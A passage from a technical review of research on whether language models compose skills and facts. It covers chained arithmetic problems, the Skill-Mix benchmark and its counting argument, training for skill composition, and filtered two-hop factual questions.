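This includes the correction for noise that the original compositionality gap lacks. The product is a reasonable baseline here because the two problems are unrelated, so a hard first problem is not especially likely to be paired with a hard second one.

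Most of the models fell below the baseline. Small and cheap models fell furthest, with shortfalls two to twelve times those of larger models from the same family. GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on the separate problems but did clearly worse on the pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, solved over 80 per cent of a set of high-school competition problems but less than 60 per cent of the chained grade-school ones. By contrast, Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink with model size, but the two studies used different measures, and Hosseini and colleagues let their models write out their reasoning before answering.

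Memorisation of the test problems is unlikely to explain the gap, because changing a number in the second problem barely affected accuracy when models solved it alone. Some models made more mistakes on the first problem when a second one followed it, often by overlooking a word such as "each" or a phrase such as "per month". Others solved the first problem but then failed the second more often than when they were given it alone. An unrelated problem earlier in the prompt barely reduced accuracy. The difficulty arose when the second problem needed the first one's answer, even though the model had already written that answer.

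Training can also improve a model's accuracy on separate problems without improving its accuracy on pairs of them. When Hosseini and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, accuracy on the pairs rose for the first 100 steps but had fallen by step 400, while accuracy on the separate problems kept rising. They interpret this as overfitting to the format of single problems.

### Matching fragments of solutions

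A year earlier, in *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had proposed a more general explanation for such failures. They studied multiplication, logic grid puzzles and the problem of picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two neighbours. They represented each solution as a graph of small steps. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, one computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, computes 7 × 4 = 28, and adds the 6 to get 34, which gives 343.

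GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written-out steps, which they call scratchpads, and when they continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. Someone who has learned long multiplication can extend it to larger numbers, though slowly and with some mistakes, so this suggests that GPT-3 had not learned a general procedure.

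Their explanation is that a transformer matches fragments of the solution graph to fragments it has seen in training. To test this, they counted how often each step in the model's solution, together with all the steps leading up to it, occurred in the training data. Fragments from correctly answered problems occurred much more often than fragments from wrongly answered ones. This correlation is consistent with matching but doesn't prove it, because simple problems may have common fragments and also be easier for a model that follows a general procedure. Fragment matching can also involve reuse. A model that applies a stored "7 × 9 = 63" wherever it is needed reuses that fact, but it lacks a procedure that works when the pattern of steps is new.

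Some correct answers involved an even more direct shortcut. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get the final 3 in 7 × 49 = 343 from the 7 and the 9 alone. Dziri and colleagues confirmed that models learned such patterns. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, which the training had not covered, 82 per cent of the correct final answers followed written steps that contained at least one error, so the written steps can't fully explain how the models reached those answers.

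Dziri and colleagues also argue that long solutions must fail because errors accumulate. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step and *c* the greatest chance that a wrong intermediate result turns into a right one at the next step. If *sₙ* is the chance of being right after *n* steps, then

*sₙ* ≤ (1 − ε)*sₙ*₋₁ + *c*(1 − *sₙ*₋₁).

As *n* grows, this bound approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). If ε is 1 per cent and *c* is 0.1 per cent, accuracy on long problems can't stay above about 9 per cent. Dziri and colleagues assume that *c* is small because a model would have to recover from an error by luck. A model that checks its work could have a much higher *c*, and if *c* were 9 per cent, the bound would rise to 90 per cent. The argument shows how models fail when they don't correct themselves, so how far it applies to newer models depends on how well they correct their errors.

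### What newer models do

Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, narrow the gap. On Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the gap was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for the reasoning model o4-mini. Reasoning models still make mistakes in their written reasoning. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote chains that were only partly correct even when the number of steps was right, and that many models added unnecessary hops to questions with no obvious stopping point.

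Longer chains of mathematical problems remained hard for the reasoning models of 2025. *R-Horizon* (2025) tested 25 of them on problems linked in the same way as the unicorns and lockers, and counted a chain as correct only if every answer in it was correct. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students, DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3 per cent of single problems and 24.6 per cent of chains of five. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 51 per cent of the chains (0.873⁵). Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large open model from Alibaba, fell from 93.7 to 69.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, where independent errors would give 72 per cent, so chaining itself had almost no effect. On the 2025 AIME the same model fell from 92.3 to 29.2 per cent, where independent errors would give 67 per cent.

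*R-Horizon* attributes few of these models' errors to carrying an answer over into the next problem. Most were mistakes within a problem, which became more frequent as chains grew longer. Models also often stopped before the last problem. A large share of their output went to the early problems, and their checks mostly covered only the current problem, which limits their ability to recover from earlier errors.

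*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still fail to solve a problem when they are given the answers to its steps. GPT-5.4 divided 354 competition-style problems into steps, and six open models attempted each step alone. They also attempted the whole problem, first without help, then with a list of the steps, and finally with the steps and their answers. In 33 to 48 per cent of the problems, a model solved every step alone but never solved the whole problem, even when given the steps and their answers.

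These figures need to be discounted heavily. The researchers chose problems that one small model had failed in all eight unaided attempts although it could solve the steps separately, so the percentages describe an unusually difficult set. A model passed a step if it succeeded at least once in eight attempts, which a model with a 20 per cent success rate would do 83 per cent of the time. The final step, which joins the others, was never tested separately because its answer would give away the solution. Removing likely grading errors lowered the range to 24 to 37 per cent. Wang, Ma and colleagues then took 18 problems they had classed as genuine failures of composition and gave them to a different model of similar size, along with all the intermediate answers. It solved 16 of them at least once. In at least one convincing case that remained, the model solved both steps in all eight attempts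 but failed the whole problem all eight times, even when given both answers. Another model solved that problem in six of eight attempts.

### Two readings of a gap that closes in writing

When GPT-3 fails the Bieber question directly but solves it with self-ask, the improvement has two possible explanations. The model may already have had reusable parts, a lookup for birth years and one for Masters winners, but no way to pass the result of one to the other inside the network. Or writing out the first answer may have changed the task. Once the model has written "1994", only the second sub-question remains, and the model had to answer that correctly for the item to count. If so, we would expect the gap to close, and its closing wouldn't show how the model handles the combined question when it can't write.

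The errors of small models give the first reading some support. In the twenty-chain test in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, models that answered wrongly typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. These models seem to have completed the first lookup but not the second. But a model could also output "Denmark" because the word often appears near "Hamlet", so this evidence is only suggestive.

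The second reading explains the factual cases with fewer assumptions, but it understates the difficulty of written composition. The question still has to be divided into sub-questions. Self-ask leaves this to the model, whereas Meng and colleagues supplied the sub-questions, and their method worked much better than a general instruction to think step by step. Hosseini and colleagues also divided the task in advance, but many models still did worse on the second problem than when they were given it alone, so answering a question after another problem in the same text is evidently different from answering it by itself.

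Training experiments also suggest that combining steps is a separate skill from solving each one. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that solved 83 per cent of single grade-school problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 69 per cent of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35 per cent. Further training on single problems raised this to 39 per cent, while training on single problems and then on two-problem chains raised it to 56 per cent. If the model had only needed to get better at single problems, training on them should have helped more. Motwani and colleagues suggest that it learned to keep track of intermediate values, and they also report gains on harder benchmarks. *Composition Collapse* found a narrower effect on questions about dates, where training on chains of one length transferred only weakly to neighbouring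 lengths.

If this skill is real, it operates on text, and a model that has it may still be unable to pass an intermediate answer it has not written down, such as 1994, to a lookup in its upper layers. Both readings also assume that the model follows the steps it writes, but *Faith and Fate* reports cases where it did not, because it gave the correct product after faulty working.

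## Skill-Mix: writing one short text that shows several skills

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can use several skills at the same time in a short piece of writing, whereas two-hop questions and chained arithmetic test steps taken in sequence. To prevent models from passing by remembering their training text, it combines skills that every model should know in ways the model has probably never seen.

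Skill-Mix uses 101 skills from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and similar subjects, all with an entry or listing in Wikipedia. It leaves out skills that turn up in almost any text by accident, and skills that combine badly with others, such as situational irony (a fire station burning down). Its 100 topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping, are uncommon in print but not obscure. Only ten of the skills and ten of the topics are public, to stop developers from training models for the test.

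For each question, the evaluator draws *k* skills and one topic at random. The prompt defines each skill, gives an example of it, and asks for a short text on the topic that shows all *k* skills. The model can then improve its answer, but the new version may have at most *k* − 1 sentences, so at least two skills must share a sentence. A language model grades the text, awarding one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length, for a maximum of *k* + 3 points.

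In one worked example, the topic is sewing and the skills are metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant distraction) and modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; hence Q"). The answer describes needles as instruments and stitches as notes in a symphony, then mentions that birdsong can sound like Mozart. The grader gave one point each for the red herring, sense and length, half a point for staying on topic, and none for modus ponens. The answer contains an "if" and a "then", but it never asserts the "if" part or draws a conclusion. Even with a full point for the metaphor, the total would be 4.5 out of 6.

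Each model wrote three answers for every combination, and the grader marked each answer three times. Yu and colleagues took the majority verdict on each criterion and kept the best of the three answers. Their main score is the share of combinations for which the best answer got full marks.

### Scores by model and number of skills

Yu and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the test, which gives no credit for a skill if the answer names it and leaves out the 17 skills that occur most often in ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of combinations that got full marks on both versions, shown separately, with GPT-4 as grader. Dashes mark tests they skipped because the model was already failing. Xwin-LM is another company's adaptation of LLaMA-2, the predecessor of Llama 3.

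| Model | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 / 95 | 68 / 66 | 52 / 48 | 36 / 12 | 29 / 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 / 40 | 20 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 4 / 0 | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42 / 38 | 22 / 6 | 9 / 0 | 8 / 0 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28 / 22 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22 / 6 | 5 / 0 | 2 / 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | – |

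Only GPT-4 could combine more than three skills with any regularity. The task is hard for people too. Yu and colleagues needed more than seven minutes per question on average when they took the test themselves with four skills. Xwin-LM had recently overtaken GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, but it did much worse on Skill-Mix. All these models are from 2023, so their scores don't show the limits of current models.

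Keeping the best of three answers makes the scores higher than a single attempt would. If attempts at the same combination are independent, GPT-4's 36 per cent at *k* = 5 implies that a single attempt succeeds between 14 and 36 per cent of the time.

The choice of grader matters even more. When LLaMA-2-70B replaced GPT-4 as the grader, its own score rose from 28 to 90 per cent at *k* = 2 and from 0 to 40 per cent at *k* = 4. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found GPT-4 more reliable. They also asked five researchers to mark five of GPT-4's answers. The researchers disagreed by about a quarter of a point on each criterion (a standard deviation of 0.26), and GPT-4's marks differed from their average by about the same amount. GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human grader, although neither people nor GPT-4 mark these texts very consistently. The researchers were stricter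 than the machine graders about whether a text made sense, a point that the machine graders awarded more than 90 per cent of the time.

### The counting argument

Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 must have produced combinations it had never seen, because the training text could not contain them all. The number of ways to choose *k* skills from a list of *N* grows roughly as *N*ᵏ. With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion sets of four and 8 trillion sets of five. The stricter test has only 84 skills, but that still allows about 31 million sets of five. Pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 3.1 billion possible requests.

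A large number of combinations is not enough for the argument, because the training text is large too. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often a given combination would occur in it. Let *p*ₛ be the average share of short passages that show a given skill, *p*ₜ the share that are on a given topic, and *L* the number of sentences in the training text, which they use as the number of passages. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that show *k* given skills on a given topic is at most

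*p*ₛᵏ × *p*ₜ × *L*.

They took random passages from RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training text, and had GPT-4 judge which skills and topics were present. From these judgements they concluded that *p*ₛ is at most 0.0144 and *p*ₜ at most 0.0022. RedPajama has fewer than 50 billion sentences. So

for *k* = 5: 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.068,

for *k* = 6: 0.0144⁶ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

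At most about 7 per cent of the five-skill combinations can therefore occur in the training text, while GPT-4 got full marks on 12 per cent. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the training text, over 40 per cent of its successes would be on combinations absent from that text. With six skills, nearly all of its successes would be. The same formula gives 4.7 for *k* = 4, so a typical four-skill combination could occur several times in the training text. GPT-4's score of 48 per cent at *k* = 4 is therefore not evidence that it can combine skills in new ways.

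The result for five skills is fragile. GPT-4's training text is secret and may be much larger than RedPajama. Skills may also cluster, since a page about bad arguments is likely to illustrate several fallacies, and Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs. Either problem would raise the estimate, and doubling it would overturn the conclusion. The number of successes is probably small too. If the stricter scores come from the original 100 draws, as seems likely, only about 39 of those draws should contain no common skill, and 12 per cent of 39 is about five.

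The result for six skills rests on even fewer successes, perhaps two or three, but it has far more room for error. The estimate would have to be about eighty times too low for all of GPT-4's successes to have come from the training text. So it is fairly safe to conclude that GPT-4 sometimes wrote texts with combinations of skills and topic that were not in its training text.

### Arora and Goyal's theory

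Arora and Goyal, two of the designers of Skill-Mix, had already given a theoretical reason to expect this. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), they argue that as models grow, they become competent at combinations of skills almost as fast as at single skills, without having to see most of the combinations.

Their theory starts from a graph with skills on one side and short texts on the other. A line connects each text to the skills that a reader needs to understand it. Arora and Goyal then make three main assumptions:

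- Each text needs *k* skills, drawn at random.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text. One example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", followed by the question of who feared violence. A model's errors on such questions closely track its excess loss, the part of its error in predicting text that a perfect model of the language would avoid.
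- Excess loss falls as models grow, at the rate that researchers have measured. Ten times more parameters and ten times more training text cut it roughly in half.

A model's competence at a skill is the share of texts needing that skill on which it answers correctly. A low average error doesn't guarantee competence at most skills, because the errors could all fall on the texts that need certain skills. But since each text needs a random set of skills, there is a limit to how unevenly the errors can fall. Suppose a model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of texts. Arora and Goyal prove that for at least a fraction 1 − α of skills, the model makes mistakes on at most a fraction βθ of the texts that need them, provided that

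*H*(θ) < *k*θ × *D*(αβ ‖ α).

Here *H* is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability θ, and *D* is the relative entropy, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. For example, if each text needs 16 skills and the model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of texts, then for at least 80 per cent of skills it makes mistakes on no more than 25 per cent of the relevant texts. The guarantee improves as *k* grows, because texts that need more skills spread the errors more evenly.

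The argument extends from single skills to pairs by joining the texts two at a time into double texts. If a larger model makes mistakes on half as many texts as before, it makes mistakes on at most as many double texts as the smaller model did on single ones. Each double text needs 2*k* random skills, or *k* random pairs, so the theorem guarantees the larger model the same competence at pairs of skills as it guaranteed the smaller model at single skills. Another tenfold increase in scale extends this to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model is good at 10,000 single skills after training on 10¹⁰ tokens, and a larger model would be good at the majority of sets of eight after 10¹³ tokens. There are about 10³² such sets, so the training text can't contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

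The theory does not explain how a model combines skills. Arora and Goyal count a model's mistake on a text against every skill the text needs, so they don't have to define combination. Their most important fact, that larger models predict unfamiliar text better, comes from experiment. If unfamiliar text is full of new combinations, a model that predicts it well must be handling them somehow. The theory shows how this success must be spread across skills and sets of skills, but a model could achieve it with reusable operations or with a great many narrower patterns.

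Skill-Mix is also only a loose test of the theory. The theory's guarantee covers questions about texts like those in the training data, while Skill-Mix requires models to write unusual ones. The three LLaMA-2 models improve with size, but they were all trained on the same text, so their scores can't show whether the number of skills doubles when model size and the amount of training text both grow tenfold.

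### From new combinations to reuse

Even if a combination of skills never occurred in training, the model may have recalled a passage that shows most of its skills. Yu and colleagues estimate that a typical set of four skills could occur in the training text several times, so a model asked for five skills might adapt a passage that shows four of them and add the last. That would also be composition, but much more modest than building a text from five separate skills.

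Many answers also place the skills side by side without making them interact. Yu and colleagues quote a text that GPT-4 wrote when asked to show metaphor, common-sense physics, self-serving bias and statistical syllogism (an argument from what is true of most cases) in a text about duelling. The narrator calls the duel a "dance with steel", compares the certainty of victory to that of an object falling, claims to be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and blames any defeat on uneven ground. Each skill has its own phrase, and we could delete one without harming the others. A model could write such a text if it had a stock way of showing each skill and could adapt each one to the topic. The limit on the number of sentences makes this harder, but a model can often get around it by joining clauses with a semicolon.

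Some skills are also easy to show. For example, almost any mention of something falling could count as common-sense physics. With five skills, GPT-4's score fell from 36 to 24 per cent when answers got no credit for skills they named, and to 12 per cent when Yu and colleagues also removed the common skills. So about two thirds of its original score depended on these two allowances. Lenient grading could explain part of the rest, because full marks with five skills require eight separate favourable judgements.

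The skills on Yu and colleagues' list also may not correspond one-to-one to operations in a network. People apply the label "metaphor" to many kinds of writing, which may not share a single operation. Asked for a text about urbanism, LLaMA-2-7B wrote that the city is a living organism. That comparison is very common, and a model could produce it without any general ability to make metaphors. Conversely, the list treats modus ponens and statistical syllogism as separate skills, but a model might produce both with much the same machinery.

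Skill-Mix therefore gives some evidence that GPT-4 reuses operations, because it could apply whatever it had learned about each skill in new combinations. It doesn't show whether those operations are as general as the skyills' labels suggest. It also doesn't test whether GPT-4 reuses stored facts, because the task doesn't depend on any particular fact.

### Training on combinations of two and three skills

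Yu and colleagues did not test the skills one at a time, so their results can't distinguish a weakness in combining skills from a weakness in the skills themselves. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested single skills and also trained models to combine them. They fine-tuned (continued training) two small open models, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, on 13,957 GPT-4 texts that had earned full marks with one, two or three skills. The table shows how often LLaMA-2-13B earned full marks, as a percentage, in tests using the whole list of skills. GPT-4 graded the texts and gave no credit for naming a skill.

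| Fine-tuned on | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Texts with one skill | 88 | 27 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Texts with one or two skills | 96 | 51 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Texts with one to three skills | 96 | 65 | 33 | 15 | 6 |

If the original model succeeded at each skill independently, it would show two skills together about 21 per cent of the time (0.46²). It managed 24 per cent, so its failures with single skills are enough to explain its failures with pairs. After training on texts with one skill, we would expect it to manage 77 per cent (0.88²), but it managed only 27. Training on single skills revealed a difficulty with combining them that the model's general weakness had hidden. The comparison is rough because the text is limited to one sentence whether it must show one skill or two, so some of the difficulty may come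 from fitting more into the same space.

Training on texts that combined two or three skills also improved the models' scores on combinations of four and five, which they had not been trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. To test this further, they held some skills out of the combinations used in training. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, while skills from logic, reasoning, theory of mind and other areas appeared only in texts with a single skill. When tested on combinations of three held-out skills, LLaMA-2-13B improved from 4 to 37 per cent and Mistral-7B from 8 to 49 per cent. Mistral-7B improved from 1 to 26 per cent with four held-out skills and from 1 to 13 per cent with five.

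Wang and colleagues' small models, which seem to have done worse than this with facts that had never served as a second hop, had learned only from artificial data. LLaMA-2 and Mistral had already been trained on a large part of the web, where logic and common sense occur together very often, so the combinations of held-out skills were new only relative to the fine-tuning data. The models may also have learned a style of writing, such as GPT-4's way of packing several ideas into one sentence without naming them. Such a procedure for arranging text would work with many skills, but it would tell us little about how a network represents them.

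Because GPT-4 might favour models trained on its own writing, Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. It gave higher scores to every model, but LLaMA-2-13B still improved from 7 to 57 per cent with three skills. They also repeated the counting argument for a training text of two trillion tokens, about what Meta used for LLaMA-2. With a text of that size, a model must succeed on more than 11 per cent of five-skill combinations for the argument to show that any of them were new. After further training on texts with four skills, both models passed this threshold on the literary and rhetorical skills (16 and 23 per cent), but neither did on the held-out skills or on the full list.

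### Learning to compose by trial and error

Fine-tuning of this kind trains a model to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Many researchers suspect that this only strengthens strategies the model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of letters. Suppose, to invent an example, that *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles its last letter. A model that knows both functions separately should be able to work out that *g*(*f*(abc)) is cbaa.

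Yuan and colleagues report that a model can learn to compose such functions through reinforcement learning, and they count this as a new skill built from old ones. The data they released on Hugging Face include training problems with one or two functions and test problems with eight. *Composition-RL* (2026) found transfer to longer chains in mathematics. Models trained on pairs of linked problems were more accurate on chains of three than models trained on single problems, scoring 69 against 40 per cent with four billion parameters and 78 against 58 per cent with thirty billion.

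Training on separate skills alone seems to be much less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often brought models above 69 per cent on separate mathematical skills, but in almost all cases they still failed problems that needed two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills did not reliably improve composition.

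It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that has never seen any. *Select and Improve* (2026) used it to train a model on chains of three to five algebra problems. The model improved substantially if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, it didn't improve at all, although it could solve the separate problems. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The difference may arise because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and a model that has never composed anything may occasionally solve a problem with two functions but almost never a chain of three to five.

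What the models learn may also depend on the form of the composition. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than in training and trees of new shapes, which suggests that they reused the smaller calculations. But they remained weak on trees with most of the operations on the right-hand side, as in 50 − (3 × (4 + 7)). This may be because a model writes from left to right and has to write the outer operation before it has worked out the inner one.

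### Skill tokens learned separately

All these studies changed the model's weights, so the training may have created the ability to combine skills instead of revealing it. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) kept the weights fixed and gave the model new "words" for skills it lacked. Each word is about twenty vectors that the model reads as if they were tokens. Training adjusts these vectors until adding them to the prompt makes the model perform the skill.

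They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding one to each, and then froze its weights. Next they trained words for two new operations. One moves the last digit to the front (472 becomes 247), and the other replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1 (472 becomes 101). In training, they combined each new operation with all but one of the old ones, which they kept for the test. On the combinations left out of training, accuracy averaged 72 per cent for the first operation and 85 per cent for the second. When training included each new operation only on its own, accuracy was 46 and 36 per cent. So a word that works alone doesn't automatically work in combination, even though the frozen network can already combine other operations.

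Berthon and colleagues also put the two separately trained words in the same prompt. The model combined their operations much better than when it had to learn both from up to a hundred worked examples of each. This is fairly direct evidence that a network can apply one general procedure to operations it learned separately. It is weaker evidence of step-by-step composition, because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. One moves digits and the other changes each digit separately, so 472 becomes 110 in either order.

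Finally, they tried the method on Skill-Mix itself, with the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They trained one word for modus ponens and another for statistical syllogism, each on 300 texts that never included the other skill. With both words in the prompt, the model usually showed both skills in one text, which it rarely did without them. Since the weights had not changed, the network must already have been able to follow two such instructions at once. But both skills are forms of argument, so they are easy to combine, and GPT-5 both wrote the training texts and graded the results. The new words may also simply be clearer instructions for skills the model already had.

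Another of their experiments bears on whether human labels correspond to operations in a network. They asked several open models to apply XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ, after seeing three examples. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy more than adding a description of the rule. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. "XNOR" is about fifteen times rarer in print, so the models had seen it far less often. A familiar label may therefore trigger a learned procedure when a less familiar label for an equally simple operation does not.

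## Two-hop questions chosen to exclude shortcuts

A model can name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year without first recalling the year, either by associating her name directly with the United States or by guessing the country that has hosted the Games most often. Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions meant to exclude both shortcuts, and tested 41 models on it.

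### The filters

One filter removes a question if its head and answer entities may have appeared together in training. It would remove the Johansson question. Because the training text was not public, Yang and colleagues instead searched about 4.8 billion documents from public collections and dropped questions whose head and answer appeared together. They also checked the pairs with Google Search, which covers pages that the collections lack.

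A filter that searches public documents in place of a model's actual training text mostly misses rare pairs of names. Suppose the public documents include a random half of the training text. The filter then has an even chance of missing a pair that occurs together once in the training text, but only about a one in a thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of missing a pair that occurs together ten times. It is therefore good at catching the pairs that the model is most likely to have memorised. In reality, nobody outside the companies knows how large the overlap is, and it isn't random, since the public collections would lack a developer's private or licensed material.

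The check for guessing, which replaces the name with "the person", doesn't catch guesses that vary with the name. Twelve countries hosted the Summer Games between 1936 and 2000, so a model that picked one of them at random for each person would be right about 8 per cent of the time, and most of those correct guesses would pass the check.

Finally, each model's score counts only the questions for which it can recall both single facts. But a model that knows both facts may also have a direct link from the question to the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of how models order the hops internally, describes shortcuts as correct combined answers from a model that fails one of the single questions. That description leaves out cases where the model knows both facts but doesn't use them to reach the answer. Of the three filters, only the co-occurrence filter is aimed at those cases.

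### Countries, years and written reasoning

The best models' latent composability was between 82 and 85 per cent when the bridge was a country and between 5 and 7 per cent when it was a year. SOCRATES has 6,975 questions with a year as the bridge, 166 with a country and 91 with something else, so an average over the whole set depends almost entirely on the year questions. A score of 83 per cent on 166 questions has a margin of error of about six points, or more if the model knows both facts for only some of them. That margin is still far too small to explain a difference of more than 75 points.

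The second relation also differs between the groups, because the same question can't be asked about both a country and a year. For example, a question might ask for a country's currency or for the winner of the Masters in a given year. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the second facts rather than the bridges. A closer comparison would use the same people's countries and birth years as bridges, and would match the second facts by how readily the model recalls them when asked directly.

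With chain of thought, composability reached 92.8 per cent. Nearly all the questions have a year as the bridge, so models can evidently use facts about years once they have written the year down. Random slips in recall are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low latent scores, because a model that writes out its steps has to recall the same two facts.

Yang and colleagues also scored models on questions that did allow shortcuts, and the scores were about three times as high. Shortcuts may account for only part of this difference. Entities that occur together also tend to be famous, and a model may find it easier to chain famous facts, so filtering out these questions may remove easy chains along with memorised answers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes from the difference that much of the models' apparent reasoning ability is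 illusory, which is a little too strong.

The low score for years is also ambiguous because it is about what the random guesser in the Olympic example would get, although guessing would succeed less often on questions with more possible answers. So the result doesn't establish that the models of 2024 ever chained facts through a year.

To see whether the models formed the bridge, Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into a second prompt designed to make the model put the vector's content into words. The bridge entity appeared in the output more often for the types of question that models answered well. The researchers also tested versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different points in training. They found that latent composability emerged during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict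 ordinary text. A model can apparently gain some ability to chain facts without being trained specifically to do so.

### Usable form or training exposure

The contrast between countries and years counts against a fully general chaining operation, unless years reach that operation in a form it can't use. When a question mentions 1984, the model reads the exact year, but in a two-hop question it has to produce the year internally, and the resulting vector might encode little more than "mid-1980s". That would be enough to tell whether Johansson is older than Justin Bieber, but not to pick an Olympic host. Many models also split "1984" into the tokens "198" and "4", whereas a well-known country often has a single token. The Patchscopes result fits this explanation, though Patchscopes may be worse at reading years for the same reasons. Yang and colleagues' earlier internal measurements also fit,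 since they gave substantial evidence for the first hop but only moderate evidence for the second.

Zhang and colleagues located where the bridge becomes available in a trained model by applying the logit lens at the token for the second relation. From layer 5 onwards, the probability of that token fell and the probability of the answer rose. They therefore took layer 5's output at the token for the first relation to be the model's representation of the bridge. Later layers have to use the information in that vector in whatever form it is encoded there.

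*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows how much the form of the bridge entity's representation can matter. Zhang and Chen used an artificial training text in which some bridge entities were never used in a two-hop example. Both a standard transformer and an ordinary looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same layers more than once, answered almost none of the two-hop questions about these entities. Zhang and Chen then built three looped models that feed the bridge into the second pass as a token embedding, the vector a model uses for a name in its input text. Two of the three answered these questions almost perfectly, but only when trained to predict just the answer. When they were trained on every token, as developers train language models, their accuracy rose and then declined, even though they could still recall both facts.

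Yang and colleagues speculate about a rival explanation, that models have had more practice with countries. A sentence saying that a Danish inventor was paid in kroner uses Denmark's currency as a second hop, but few writers mention that a singer was born in the year Olazábal won the Masters. The co-occurrence filter removes questions whose own head and answer appear together, but a model may still have practised the same second fact with other heads. That practice could give it the extra copies of facts about countries, in its upper layers, that it needs to answer in a single pass. The number of copies needed is probably not the obstacle for years, since well-known people of the last two centuries were born in roughly as many different years as there are countries. Models may lack those copies because predicting ordinary text rarely requires them.

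Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested the effect of exposure directly. They invented 100,000 people, each with six biographical facts, a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2-style models on all of them. For one group of people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. They then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of this group and tested them on the rest. In the best condition, the models correctly answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. For people whose facts had never occurred in combination, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in every condition. Missing facts can't explain this failure, because the models in the best condition correctly answered 82 per cent of one-hop questions about the same people.

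It's less clear that the models chained two facts when they succeeded. Training sentences that gave the combined answer without naming the bridge raised accuracy to between 54 and 71 per cent when used alone, while sentences that named the bridge left it at 2 per cent. A sentence without the bridge puts the head next to the answer, so the models could have stored a direct link, the kind of shortcut Yang and colleagues designed their filter to exclude. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable way of composing facts.

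Exposure and usable form may be two parts of one explanation, because a model could learn through practice to put a bridge into a form that its upper layers can use. But they predict different results for one experiment. A researcher could take a clear internal representation of 1984 from a prompt that names the year and insert it, at a suitable layer, into the question about Johansson. If the form of the year is the obstacle, this method should correct the model's answers to most year questions. If the upper layers lack the facts, it should help only with facts that writers often mention in passing with a year, such as the moon landing in 1969.

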